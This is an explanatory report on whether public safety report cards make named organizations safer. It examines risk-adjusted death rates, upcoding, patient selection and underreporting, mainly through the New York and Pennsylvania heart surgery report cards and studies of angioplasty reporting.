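# Does publicly naming organizations in safety reporting make them safer? Evidence from hospitals, workplaces and AI companies

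## What a published safety figure measures and how it can be changed

Governments, researchers and journalists sometimes publish safety results for named organizations, such as deaths by hospital, violations by mine or crashes by car maker. A table of these results is a report card, and one that ranks the organizations from best to worst is a league table. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economic research, traces compulsory disclosure of product quality in the United States to the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. New York State has published each hospital's deaths after heart surgery since 1990, and public databases now count AI incidents, in some cases by the company that built the system.

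It is harder to show that publication makes the named organizations safer than to show that it improves their figures. A hospital's risk-adjusted death rate can fall because surgeons and nurses make fewer fatal mistakes, but also because surgeons turn away the patients most likely to die or the hospital records the same patients as sicker than before. Similarly, a count of incidents can fall because staff stop filing reports.

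### Why anyone publishes by name

Publishing organizations' names could make their work safer in two ways. Customers may leave organizations with bad figures, or the organizations may improve to protect their reputation, whether or not customers leave. Berwick, James and Coye (2003), in *Connections between quality measurement and improvement*, made a similar distinction in health care between selection, where people use the figures to choose among competing providers, and change in how providers deliver care. They thought neither worked reliably at the time, and blamed poor measurements and a lack of skill and capacity. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005) gave concern for public image, along with market share, as a reason for providers to respond. Bevan, Evans and Nuti (2019), in *Reputations count*, argue that reputation drives improvement more than choice and competition do.

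The evidence in Dranove and Jin's review points the same way but is not conclusive. Published ratings of health plans led only 0.7 percent of retired US federal employees to switch plans. After Los Angeles County had restaurants post hygiene grades in 1998, hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent, largely because restaurants and people cooking at home became cleaner rather than because diners moved to cleaner restaurants. Neither theory easily explains the change among home cooks, who were not graded. In Massachusetts, larger water suppliers that had to mail contaminant reports to their customers cut violations by 30 to 44 percent, even though few households can choose their supplier. Across 42 states, however, accountability laws raised school test scores, but publishing school report cards had no effect of its own.

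### The adjusted death rate

The simplest figure, deaths divided by patients, penalizes any hospital that takes sicker people, as large teaching hospitals tend to. Publishers of hospital death rates therefore apply risk adjustment, a statistical correction for how ill the patients were before treatment. The usual steps appear in the New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018). Hospitals send in about 40 characteristics of each patient, such as age and kidney failure. Analysts work out which of these predict death and by how much, and so give every patient a predicted probability of dying. The sum of those probabilities over one hospital's patients is its expected deaths, the number who would die if the hospital performed at the state average. Then:

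adjusted death rate = (observed deaths / expected deaths) × overall rate

The overall rate is the share of all patients in the state who died. A ratio above one means more patients died than expected given their condition. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, uses nearly the same formula for deaths after heart attacks.

Suppose a hospital has 200 patients and 5 of them die, a raw death rate of 2.5 percent, which is also the state average. Its patients were fairly healthy and the model predicts only 4 deaths, so its adjusted rate is (5 / 4) × 2.5 = 3.1 percent. The hospital then reviews its charts and records an additional illness, such as chronic lung disease, for 40 patients. If each entry adds one percentage point to that patient's predicted risk of death, expected deaths rise by 40 × 0.01 = 0.4, to 4.4. The adjusted rate falls to (5 / 4.4) × 2.5 = 2.8 percent, although neither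 the care nor the number of deaths has changed.

Upcoding means recording more or graver conditions, which lowers a hospital's adjusted death rate. It isn't always dishonest. If the 40 patients really had lung disease, the correct rate is 2.8 percent, not 3.1. Only their charts can show whether they did, because the calculation is the same either way. New York's analysts fit their model to the same operations they grade, so expected deaths across the state add up to actual deaths, and one hospital's extra codes make the others look slightly worse. If many hospitals upcode, a recorded illness becomes a weaker predictor of death because patients who aren't very ill also carry the code, as Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues (2017) point out in *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 2*.

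A hospital can also lower its rate more directly, by leaving a patient who died out of the data it reports. In the hypothetical hospital, omitting one death would lower the adjusted rate to about 2.5 percent, a bigger drop than the 40 extra codes produced. Reviewers of the New York data have found omitted cases in which the patient had died.

### Why one refused patient can matter

Suppose that one of the five patients who died had a predicted risk of 5 percent, but the surgeon, who had seen how frail the patient was, privately put it at 50. Among the other 199 patients, there were 4 deaths against 3.95 expected, so the hospital's adjusted rate is 2.53 percent if the surgeon refuses to operate. If the surgeon operates, the rate is 2.50 percent if the patient lives and 3.13 percent if the patient dies. Operating can therefore lower the rate by 0.03 of a percentage point or raise it by 0.6.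 At a true risk of 5 percent, these changes balance out on average, as they should under fair risk adjustment. At 50 percent, operating raises the rate by nearly 0.3 of a point on average, even if it is the patient's best chance of survival. This increase comes entirely from the gap between the true and predicted risks. If the predicted risk were also 50 percent, operating would barely change the rate on average.

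Patient selection means accepting or refusing patients based on their likely effect on the published figure. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three theoretical reasons to expect it. The first, described above, is that doctors know more about their patients than even a detailed database contains. "Diabetes", for example, covers both mild and severe cases. The second applies even without this private knowledge. If good and bad surgeons differ most in their results with very sick patients, a bad surgeon who treats only healthy ones will get results almost as good as anyone's, and readers of the report card can no longer tell the two apart. The third is fear of bad luck. Even when the risk adjustment is right on average, sick patients' results vary more around the prediction, and a few unlucky deaths that put a surgeon at the bottom of the ranking harm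 the surgeon's reputation more than an equal run of good luck would help it.

Small numbers make that fear worse, and they are common. In 2015, 38 hospitals in New York State performed bypass surgery (an operation that routes blood around blocked heart arteries) on 8,356 patients, of whom 130 (1.56 percent) died, according to the state's Department of Health. The smallest program had 31 patients and one death. Its adjusted death rate was 4.75 percent, about three times the state rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.06 to 26.44 percent. If that patient had lived, the rate would have been zero. The difference from the state rate was statistically significant at only one of the 38 hospitals.

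Surgeons may still overestimate how much hard cases hurt their published figures. Shahian and colleagues describe an analysis by Englum and colleagues of 494,955 bypass patients at 1,002 American sites between 2008 and 2010. The fifth of sites with the highest predicted risk had 0.80 deaths for every one expected given their patients' condition. Results were similar when Englum's team pooled each hospital's riskiest patients from three years into one imaginary "nightmare year". On this evidence, refusing patients with a high predicted risk does not improve a hospital's figure on average. The analysis is less relevant to the frail patient above, because the team sorted hospitals by predicted risk, whereas the patients who hurt a hospital's figure are those whose true risk exceeds the prediction. The hospitals that take the sickest patients may also be better hospitals. Shahian and colleagues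 acknowledge that a few patients with rare, dangerous conditions missing from the model could shift a small provider's result. A surgeon who believes the risk adjustment is unfair may also refuse patients even if that belief is wrong.

### Counting incidents

Deaths are hard to overlook, and New York checks those within 30 days of surgery against city, state and national death records, so hospitals have little control over how many are counted. They can change their published death rate mainly through which patients they operate on and how ill they record those patients as being. An incident, by contrast, is counted only if somebody notices the event, recognizes it as an incident and files a report.

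Many tallies of incidents are also bare counts, which mix safety with size. An airline that flies twice as many miles as its rival, equally safely, will have about twice as many incidents. Dividing by exposure, the amount of activity in which an incident could occur, turns the count into a rate. Hospitals' reporting rates, in reports per 1,000 patient days, are of this kind. The division takes care of size and nothing else, because the top of the fraction still consists of reports:

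reports = events × share detected × share reported

In a hypothetical example, organizations A and B are the same size. A has 100 events, and its staff detect 80 percent of them and report 90 percent of those they detect, which makes 72 reports. B has 200 events, and its staff detect 30 percent and report half of those, which makes 30 reports. A has half as many events as B but more than twice as many reports, so the safer organization looks worse. Dividing both counts by the same exposure does not change their order. If B then halved its events and doubled its detection rate, it would still file 30 reports, and its annual figures would not show either improvement.

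The share of harm events that real hospitals record can be about as low as B's. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) had identified harm events among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. For its report *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, it asked the hospitals whether their own incident reporting or surveillance systems contained those events. The replies covered 266 events at 154 hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Of these, 49 percent were absent from the hospitals' systems, and the investigators could not tell for another 16 percent. Staff had not regarded 46 percent of the missed events as harm. So the shortfall came partly from how staff defined harm, and only partly from people failing to look for events or not reporting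 them.

The share reported to outside authorities was lower still. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they captured, but they reported only 5, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. If hospitals capture 35 to 51 percent of events, depending on the unclear cases, and report a third of those they must, then about 12 to 17 percent of reportable events reach an authority. This estimate is crude because it relies on only 15 events, and hospitals may capture the most serious events more reliably than the rest.

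Underreporting, the failure to report events that met the definition, can distort rankings when it varies between organizations, and detection, at least, does vary. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, studied blood clots after surgery in 954,926 Medicare discharges from 2,786 hospitals. The quarter of hospitals that scanned least for clots did 32 scans per 1,000 patients and had a risk-adjusted rate of 5.0 clots per 1,000, compared with 167 scans and 13.5 clots in the quarter that scanned most. More clots could have prompted more scans, so this correlation alone is weak evidence that scanning raised the rate. But hospitals with more accreditations and other marks of quality had a higher clot rate than those with the fewest (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8) even though they gave preventive treatment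 slightly more often (95.5 percent of the time against 93.3), which is easier to explain if they were looking harder for clots.

### Four ways to a better figure

An organization can get better safety figures by doing the work more safely, avoiding risky cases, changing the records, or detecting and reporting less. This list adapts the management writer Brian Joiner's three ways to get better numbers, which Hunter relates in *Distorting the System, Distorting the Data or Improving the System*. Joiner counts the last two as one, distorting the data, but this report separates them because altered records and missing reports leave different traces.

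Safer work should show up in outcomes that the organization neither selects nor records. In the Los Angeles example, hospitals rather than restaurants counted the admissions. For surgery, the nearest equivalent is deaths among everyone who might have needed the operation. A difference-in-differences study would compare the change in those deaths in places that adopted a report card with the change over the same years in places that did not. Even a real gain may be achieved by neglecting something nobody publishes. Dranove and Jin, citing work by Lu, report that after the US government began publishing some of its quality measures for nursing homes, the homes improved insignificantly on those measures and got worse on the unpublished ones.

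To detect whether surgeons avoid sicker patients, Dranove and colleagues proposed comparing the health of bypass patients with that of heart attack patients. People who survive the first moments of a heart attack generally end up in a hospital, while bypass surgery is mostly elective, so surgeons have more choice over whom they treat. If bypass patients become healthier over the years and heart attack patients do not, surgeons are probably selecting healthier patients. That may be harmless, or even good, if the people they refuse had little to gain from surgery. To find out, researchers have to follow the refused patients too, because deaths after surgery can fall while deaths among all candidates for surgery rise.

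A sudden rise in recorded illness is suspicious if patients' ages and other facts that are hard to alter stay the same, but more careful record keeping would produce the same pattern. An auditor therefore has to check whether the patients' charts support the codes. Shahian and colleagues also recommend comparing the list of cases a hospital submits with its operating room log, which would reveal any patient who died after surgery and was left out of the data.

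A fall in detection or reporting is the hardest change to see from outside, because most people have only the reported data, which omit the missing events. An independent search for events, such as the inspector general's, can directly estimate the shares of events detected and reported. Without such a search, the mix of reports helps a little, because deaths are harder to leave out than near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. If reports of near misses fall while reports of deaths hold steady, the likelier explanation is that staff are noticing or reporting fewer near misses.

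## Bypass surgery report cards in New York and Pennsylvania

In 1988, New York State's health commissioner saw figures showing that deaths and complications after heart surgery had varied widely among hospitals for several years. The figures could not show whether the hospitals with many deaths gave worse care or took sicker patients. In 1989 the state's Department of Health began collecting details of every patient's condition before surgery, and in December 1990 it published each hospital's death rate for bypass surgery, adjusted for how sick its patients were. According to Mount Sinai's *Cardiac Surgery Reporting in NY State*, the department first gave the New York Times a version with numbers instead of hospitals' names, and the names came out the next day.

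The department did not want to name surgeons, and it fought a lawsuit in which the newspaper Newsday sought their death rates under the state's Freedom of Information Law. Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono (1996) explain in *Benefits and Hazards of Reporting Medical Outcomes Publicly* that the department objected because most surgeons operate too seldom in a year for their death rates to be stable, and readers could easily misinterpret the wide confidence intervals. But the director of Public Citizen's Health Research Group, a consumer organization, told the Los Angeles Times for *Are Patients Entitled to Know Doctor's Record of Competence?* that he saw no reason to limit what patients learn about their doctors, short of an invasion of privacy.

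The department lost, and the surgeons' rates, published on December 18, 1991, bore out its worry. Mukamel, Weimer and colleagues (2004) report in *Quality Report Cards, Selection of Cardiac Surgeons, and Racial Disparities* that the median adjusted rate in that first list was 3.51 percent, with a range from zero to 62.26 percent. The highest rate almost certainly reflects a handful of operations.

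Pennsylvania followed in November 1992, when a state agency, the Pennsylvania Health Care Cost Containment Council, published adjusted death rates for hospitals and surgeons together. Its *1994-95 CABG Research Methods and Results* also explains how the council calculated each hospital's average charge.

In both states, people choosing a hospital from a report card were relying on results that were two or three years old. Pennsylvania's first report covered operations from 1990, and New York did not release its 1999 results until September 2002.

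### The fall in deaths

Hannan and colleagues (1994) produced the best-known evidence for the report cards by studying all 57,187 patients who had bypass surgery without other heart surgery in New York between 1989 and 1992. The adjusted death rate fell 41 percent, from 4.17 to 2.45 percent. The rate fell among the best, middle and worst thirds of providers, as Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a review of the research on such report cards.

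Hannan's team had no comparison group, and deaths after bypass surgery were falling across the country. *Cardiac Surgery Report Cards* (Shahian, Normand and colleagues, 2001) argues that this national decline makes it hard to credit publication with New York's results. Peterson and colleagues (1998) compared New York with the rest of the United States, using Medicare patients aged 65 and over. Between 1987 and 1992, the share who died within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33 percent in New York and 19 percent nationwide. If New York had improved only at the national rate, it would still have achieved more than half of this reduction. By 1992 New York had the lowest adjusted death rate of any state, according to California Healthline's *Cardiac Care*.

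Evidence from Massachusetts, which had no report card, makes the case for publication look even weaker. Ghali, Ash and colleagues (1997), in *Statewide Quality Improvement Initiatives and Mortality After Cardiac Surgery*, tracked adjusted deaths at the 12 Massachusetts hospitals that performed heart surgery, excluding one for military veterans. The declines in New York and Massachusetts from 1990 to 1992 were not significantly different. However, with only 12 Massachusetts hospitals, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

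### Hospitals with bad marks and surgeons who left

New York flags hospitals whose adjusted death rates are significantly above or below the state average. In *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004) looked for effects of these flags within the state by comparing each hospital before and after its first flag. They used monthly data from 1991 to 1999 and controlled for changes that affected the whole state.

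Hospitals flagged for high mortality had an average adjusted death rate of 3.82 percent beforehand. Their rate was 1.2 percentage points lower in the following 12 months, and the improvement lasted about three years. Hospitals flagged for low mortality showed little change.

The marked hospitals also treated fewer patients, about 4.9 fewer a month at first; the average hospital did roughly 50 bypass operations a month. The entire drop was among patients with a below-average predicted risk of death. The number of high-risk patients did not fall, so as far as the state's patient data can show, these hospitals did not improve their rates by turning such patients away.

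Some of the improvement would probably have occurred without publication. A hospital gets a bad mark partly because of poor care and partly because of bad luck, and the bad luck usually doesn't repeat, so its next results would look better even if it changed nothing. Cutler and colleagues do not separate this effect from the effect of the mark. Luck is less likely to explain the loss of low-risk patients, since chance variation in deaths has no obvious bearing on how many people come for surgery.

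It is less clear whether patients were choosing other hospitals. Surgeons at the marked hospitals may have done fewer operations, or left. In surveys, cardiologists, the heart specialists who refer patients for surgery, said they made little use of the reports. But Mukamel and colleagues found that surgeons' death rates did affect which surgeon a patient had. They studied 13,078 Medicare patients who had bypass surgery in New York in 1991 and 1992, and divided each surgeon's adjusted death rate into a part that patients and their doctors could have guessed from things like the surgeon's hospital and years of experience, and a part they could not. Before publication, the part they could not have guessed had no significant effect on which surgeon a patient had. Afterwards, each extra percentage point of it cut a surgeon's odds of being selected by about 6 percent.

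Looking back 15 years after the program began, Jha and Epstein (2006), in *The Predictive Accuracy of the New York State Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery Report-Card System*, found no link between a hospital's or surgeon's performance and later changes in market share. Because they analyzed all providers over many years, they could have missed an effect limited to a few hospitals marked in the reports or to the months after a release. Still, most patients seem not to have used information that could have helped them. Those who picked a top performer from the latest available report were about half as likely to die as those who picked from the bottom quarter. According to MDedge, the study found an adjusted death rate of 1.58 percent for patients of the best tenth of surgeons and 3.20 percent for patients of the worst tenth.

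Surgeons reacted more than patients did. After a report card came out, 20 percent of the surgeons in the bottom quarter stopped doing bypass surgery in New York, compared with 5 percent of the rest. The researchers traced 25 of those who had stopped. Nine had retired, seven had taken nonclinical jobs, and nine were still doing bypass surgery elsewhere, so their departure from New York did not make patients safer overall. Of 18 who answered a survey, 10 said the report card had not influenced their decision, MDedge reports. Some may have been reluctant to admit that it had, but surgeons close to retirement or with few patients might have both poor results and other reasons to stop.

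### Sicker patients on paper

The adjusted death rate depends on both actual and expected deaths, and in New York both changed. Between 1989 and 1992, the raw death rate in Hannan's study fell 21 percent, from 3.52 to 2.78 percent, about half the percentage fall in the adjusted rate. The expected death rate rose from 2.62 to 3.54 percent because hospitals recorded their patients as considerably sicker. If it had stayed at 2.62 percent, the adjusted rate for 1992 would have been about 3.3 percent instead of 2.45. Roughly half of the improvement in the adjusted rate therefore came from how hospitals recorded their patients' condition before surgery.

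Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, examined those records. Between 1989 and 1991, the share of bypass patients with recorded chronic lung disease rose from 6.9 to 17.4 percent, and the share with recorded congestive heart failure rose from 1.7 to 7.6 percent. Surgeons may have been taking on harder cases, but hardly enough of them to more than double one disease and quadruple another in two years. Green and Wintfeld estimated that changes in recording could account for 41 percent of the fall in the adjusted death rate. (It is a coincidence that the adjusted rate itself fell by 41 percent.)

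An innocent explanation is that hospitals began recording illnesses their patients had had all along. In 1989 the reporting system was new and nobody outside the department saw the results, so hospitals had little reason to fill in every box. They had more reason once their names were attached to the rates. The department also guards against false entries by looking for hospitals that report a condition unusually often, comparing the data with its other databases, and checking a sample of patients' charts.

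Those checks can detect a hospital that reports lung disease its patients don't have, but they don't make the comparison with 1989 reliable. If hospitals failed to record many real illnesses that year, expected deaths were too low and the adjusted rate of 4.17 percent was too high. The fall to 2.45 percent would then exaggerate the improvement, even if every illness recorded in 1992 was real.

Changes in recording cannot explain the drop in raw deaths, nor can they explain the results of Peterson's comparison of New York with the country, which also used raw deaths. But a raw death rate could fall without any improvement in care if the mix of patients having surgery changed.

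### Patients whom surgeons turned away

Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed heart surgeons and cardiologists in Pennsylvania about the state's report card. According to Dranove and colleagues, 63 percent of the surgeons said the report card led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59 percent of the cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

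In a survey described by Leivaditis and colleagues, New York surgeons were asked about two patients with equal risk. One needed bypass surgery, which counted toward the published rates, and the other needed repair of a torn aorta, which did not. Sixty-six percent of the surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on the bypass patient. Because the risk was the same for both patients, this is more informative than a general question about caution. Still, surgeons who disliked the report cards had an incentive to describe them as harmful, and neither survey counted the patients whom surgeons actually refused.

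If New York's surgeons refused risky patients, some of those patients should have gone to other states for surgery. Omoigui and colleagues (1996) checked the records of 9,442 bypass operations performed from 1989 to 1993 at the Cleveland Clinic, a large heart surgery center in Ohio. Patients from New York had a higher expected death rate than the clinic's other patients. The researchers took this as a sign that publication was driving high-risk patients out of New York.

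Peterson's team reached the opposite conclusion. Among New Yorkers aged 65 and over who had bypass surgery, the share treated out of state fell from 12.5 percent in 1987 to 11.3 percent in 1992. Older New Yorkers also became more likely to have bypass surgery after a heart attack. *Publishing CABG results may mean better outcomes*, a report for clinicians, presents the study as an answer to critics who said New York's surgeons routinely sent risky patients elsewhere.

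Both findings could be true, since fewer people may have left New York while those who did leave were sicker. But one famous clinic attracts unusually difficult cases from everywhere, and its data can't be used to count the New Yorkers who had surgery in their own state or went without. Peterson's count covers the whole elderly population, so it is better evidence about how many patients left. It is weaker evidence about the very sickest, who are too few to change a statewide total much, and no evidence about patients who never had surgery.

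Surgeons may also have treated race as a sign of higher risk when they couldn't see everything about a patient's health. This could explain a finding by Werner and colleagues (2005) in *Racial Profiling*. After New York released its report card, the gap in bypass surgery rates between white heart attack patients and Black and Hispanic ones widened there, but not in the comparison states. Over the following years it shrank to about its earlier size. Black patients' use of the report cards is an unlikely cause, since Mukamel and colleagues found that published rates affected the choice of surgeon about equally for Black and white patients. However, their study included only people who had surgery, and the widening gap concerned who got it at all.

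### Following everyone with a heart attack

Dranove and colleagues studied nearly everyone on Medicare who entered a hospital with a new heart attack between 1987 and 1994, about 1.77 million people. They chose this group to include patients whom surgeons refused as well as those who had surgery. Report cards should not change who has a heart attack and enters a hospital, since it is an emergency. But they could still affect these patients' care, because in 1994, 16 percent of elderly heart attack patients had bypass surgery within a year. They separately studied about 968,000 Medicare patients who had bypass surgery, with or without a heart attack.

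They needed a measure of illness that surgeons could not adjust. They used the amount Medicare and the patient had paid for hospital stays in the year before the heart attack or surgery, and checked it against the number of days spent in the hospital. The measure is crude because most patients had no hospital spending that year, and it cannot distinguish mild heart disease from severe. But the bills date from before the treatment, so a hospital could not raise them to improve its place on the report card.

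Dranove and colleagues then used difference-in-differences to compare New York and Pennsylvania with the other states. This removes the effect of national trends such as better drugs, provided that the two states would have followed the same trends as the others without report cards. The full model also controls for permanent differences between states, changes shared by all states in each year, and patients' age, sex, race and rural residence. They assumed that Pennsylvania's report card took effect in 1993. For New York they tried both 1991, the year after hospitals' results first appeared, and 1993, in case surgeons responded only once the report card listed them individually.

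In the raw figures, average hospital spending in the year before bypass surgery fell by 7.0 percent in New York and Pennsylvania between 1990 and 1994 and rose by 0.1 percent in the other states, a difference of about 7 points. In nearby Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, it fell by 1.6 percent. Among heart attack patients, spending rose by 8.5 percent in the two report card states and 9.4 percent elsewhere, a difference of less than one point. Patients who had bypass surgery in New York and Pennsylvania were becoming healthier, while the people who might need it were not. In the full model, the relative decline in illness among bypass patients was between 3.7 and 5.3 percent.

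Report cards also seem to have sent patients to more suitable hospitals. After report cards were introduced, hospitals that did not train doctors treated much healthier bypass patients, while bypass patients at teaching hospitals were about as ill as before. Teaching hospitals' heart attack patients were sicker on average than before. If teaching hospitals are better at treating very ill people, as the authors assume, this shift was a benefit. It also means that some of the patients whom one hospital avoided were treated at another.

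The share of heart attack patients who had bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 or 0.9 percentage points, depending on the starting date used for New York, from a base of 13.1 percent. The whole increase was among healthier patients, defined here as those with no hospital stay in the year before their heart attack. The sicker patients, about 29 percent of the total, were no more likely to have surgery than before.

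The table gives the estimated effects on both groups in percentage points, calculated from the coefficients that Dranove and colleagues report. Where there are two figures, the first is the estimate if New York's report card took effect in 1991, and the second is the estimate if it took effect in 1993.

| Within a year of the heart attack | No hospital stay in the year before | Hospital stay in the year before |
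|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgery | +0.8 / +1.4 | +0.2 / −0.1 |
| Readmission with heart failure | −0.2 / −0.2 | +2.1 / +2.1 |
| Readmission with another heart attack | −0.2 / −0.1 | +0.4 / +0.4 |
| Death | +0.4 / +0.1 | +0.4 / +0.8 |

The clearest harm is in heart failure, in which a damaged heart pumps too little blood. Readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.1 points among sicker patients and fell by 0.2 points among healthier ones. Dranove and colleagues describe the difference, about 2.3 points, as the increase among sicker patients, and compare it with a base of 9.4 percent. That base is the 1994 rate for all heart attack patients, and sicker patients started from a higher one. Even so, two extra readmissions for every 100 sicker patients is a large effect.

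The evidence on deaths is mixed. About 33 percent of heart attack patients died within a year. The report cards appeared to raise this rate by 0.45 percentage points on average, but the increase was not statistically significant. For sicker patients, the increase was statistically significant with the later starting date, at 0.8 percentage points, but not with the earlier one.

Hospital spending in the year after a heart attack also rose, by roughly 4 percent. The paper concluded that patients and society were worse off, at least at first, because they paid more while healthier patients gained little and sicker patients did considerably worse.

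### Why surgical deaths fell while other results worsened

When Dranove and colleagues applied the usual method to their own data and looked only at bypass patients, the report cards appeared to work. Deaths within a year of surgery fell by about one percentage point relative to other states, similar to the 0.7-point fall in 30-day deaths Peterson's team had found. Dranove and colleagues think deaths fell because surgeons shifted toward healthier patients, not because care improved.

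A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Of 1,000 candidates for surgery, 800 are healthier and 200 are sicker. Healthier patients have a 2 percent chance of dying within a year whether or not they have surgery. Sicker patients have a 10 percent chance with surgery and a 20 percent chance without it. At first, surgeons operate on 300 healthier and 100 sicker patients. After a report card appears, they operate on 340 healthier and 60 sicker patients.

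| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 400 | 400 |
| Expected deaths among patients who had surgery | 16 (4.0%) | 12.8 (3.2%) |
| Expected deaths among the other candidates | 30 | 37.2 |
| Expected deaths among all 1,000 candidates | 46 (4.6%) | 50 (5.0%) |

The death rate after surgery falls by 0.8 points, although no surgeon has improved. Across all candidates, four more people die, because surgeons operated on 40 patients who gained nothing from surgery instead of 40 who needed it. Full risk adjustment would remove the apparent improvement, but some of it remains if the model leaves out part of what makes the sicker patients sick.

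It is harder to show that selecting healthier patients explains the whole fall in deaths after surgery in New York and Pennsylvania. In the paper's data, the fall hardly shrinks after adjusting for whether a patient had been in the hospital the year before, so surgeons' preference for patients without a recent hospital stay cannot explain it. Either surgeons also selected patients on things that insurance claims do not show, such as frailty, or surgical care improved, or both. Cutler and colleagues found improvement at marked hospitals, which kept their high-risk patients, and this suggests that better care accounts for some of the fall.

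Lost operations can explain only part of the harm to sicker heart attack patients. Their rate of bypass surgery barely changed, and even counting the drop in angioplasties, the two treatments together fell by only about 1.3 to 1.9 per 100 patients. Readmissions for heart failure rose by 2.1 per 100, so some of the increase would remain unexplained even if every lost procedure had led to a readmission. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays contributed, since patients in the two states became less likely to have treatment within a day of arriving, and that hospitals changed the care of sick patients in other ways that the data do not show. This is plausible, but much of the worst result still has no direct explanation.

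### How far the findings reach

Only two states had these report cards, so anything else that changed heart care in New York or Pennsylvania in the early 1990s could be mistaken for an effect of publication. Dranove and colleagues checked for this in several ways. They found no sign that report cards changed how many older people entered hospitals with heart attacks. When they used only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey for comparison, the shift toward healthier patients was larger. Bypass surgery rose by about one percentage point among healthier patients and fell by about one percentage point among sicker ones. Sicker patients still did worse, though the increase in spending was no longer statistically significant.

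Another test allowed New York and Pennsylvania to have their own steady trends over time, in case they had been drifting away from the other states before the report cards. The average increase in heart failure readmissions then fell from 0.5 points in the main analysis to almost nothing. Sicker patients still fared worse than healthier ones by about as much as in the main analysis. The study is therefore better evidence that report cards redistributed harm and benefit between patients than that they made the average patient worse off.

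The paper also covers only people aged 65 and over, and at most the first four years of publication, when most of the same surgeons were still working. The departures that Jha and Epstein found, and any investment hospitals made in better care, could have brought benefits later. The paper acknowledges this and does not claim that report cards are harmful in general.

They suspected that grouping published deaths by operation rather than by illness was part of the problem. Surgeons can keep a patient out of bypass results by not operating, but hospitals cannot so easily exclude heart attack patients from heart attack results. In California and Wisconsin, which published results by illness during these years, they found no robust sign that surgeons turned to healthier patients. Heart failure readmissions there fell by 0.6 points relative to states without report cards. The comparison is only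 suggestive, because those report cards used less detailed data and California's had been in effect for just a year.

More than two decades later, Leivaditis and colleagues conclude that publication has brought "modest but meaningful improvements" in heart surgery results. They also call the avoidance of high-risk patients its most consistently documented unwanted effect. They want publishers to explain the uncertainty in the figures, keep improving risk adjustment, and attribute results more to the team or hospital than to the individual surgeon. They chose the studies for their narrative review by judgment and did not formally rate them for bias. Their main figure for the benefits is Hannan's 41 percent, but they present it without the national decline in deaths or the rise in recorded illness, so "modest" describes the evidence better than that figure does.

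## Angioplasty reports and the exclusion of patients in shock

Angioplasty opens a blocked heart artery through a thin tube. Bypass surgery is mostly elective, but doctors often perform angioplasty as an emergency, soon after a heart attack. Hospital records also include the heart attack patients who did not get the procedure, so angioplasty is a good test of patient selection. New York began publishing deaths after angioplasty in the early 1990s. Pennsylvania followed in 2001 and Massachusetts in 2005, according to Medical Xpress' *Rates of procedures such as angioplasty lower in states with public reporting* (2012).

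Doctors worried about their published figures have most reason to avoid patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts are too weak to supply the body with blood. *Cause and preventability of in-hospital mortality after PCI* (Moroni, Seth and colleagues, 2024) draws on reviews of 1,163 deaths after angioplasty at 39 hospitals in Michigan, which does not publish such deaths. About 2 percent of the hospitals' angioplasty patients arrived in shock, but they accounted for 48 percent of the deaths. These figures imply that about 26 percent of the patients in shock died, compared with 0.7 percent of the others. Reviewers judged 90 percent of the deaths unpreventable or only slightly preventable, but they worked at the hospitals where the patients died and may have been lenient.

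These patients also have a lot to gain. In a trial described in the review *Management of cardiogenic shock*, doctors quickly restored blood flow to the heart in one group of shock patients and gave the other group intensive drug treatment first. After six months, 50 percent of the first group and 63 percent of the second had died. At those rates, a doctor who quickly restores blood flow in 100 such patients saves about 13 lives but still has about 50 deaths on record.

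### Fewer angioplasties in the reporting states

Earlier studies had relied on angioplasty registries, which leave out patients whom doctors considered for the procedure and turned down. *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes* (Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2012) instead used Medicare records of patients admitted to hospitals with heart attacks between 2002 and 2010. The records covered 49,660 patients in New York, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts, which had public reporting, and 48,142 in seven nearby states without it. The main comparison covered only 2010 and included 30,745 patients, according to MDedge's *Use of PCI for MI Drops With Public Reporting of Patient Outcomes*.

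| Patients in 2010 | Angioplasty in reporting states | Angioplasty in other states | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heart attacks | 37.7% | 42.7% | 0.82 |
| Major heart attacks | 61.8% | 68.0% | 0.73 |
| Shock or cardiac arrest | 41.5% | 46.7% | 0.79 |

The odds are the share of patients who had angioplasty divided by the share who did not. A ratio of 0.82 therefore means 18 percent lower odds after adjusting for patients' illnesses, not 18 percent fewer procedures. The unadjusted rate of angioplasty was about 12 percent lower. "Major" heart attacks are those that show a pattern called ST elevation on an electrocardiogram, and they are the heart attacks for which the case for angioplasty is strongest. In heart attacks without this pattern, the rates were 30.3 and 33.7 percent, and the adjusted odds were similar.

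Joynt and colleagues could not tell whether doctors in the reporting states avoided patients who would have benefited or whether publication led them to drop futile or unnecessary procedures. The large gap in angioplasty rates for major heart attacks favors the first explanation, since angioplasty is least likely to be pointless for these patients.

Within 30 days, 12.8 percent of patients died in the reporting states and 12.1 percent in the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Patients in shock or cardiac arrest were also no more likely to die in the reporting states. Joynt suggested in an interview for *Public reporting reduces PCI rates in AMI patients* that many procedures in this group may be futile, because the patients' median age was 80 and nearly half die. But the study could easily have missed harm from avoided procedures. If avoiding angioplasty causes 13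 extra deaths per 100 patients, as in the trial, then 5 fewer procedures per 100 patients would lead to less than one extra death per 100, which is far too small a difference to detect among 2,194 patients.

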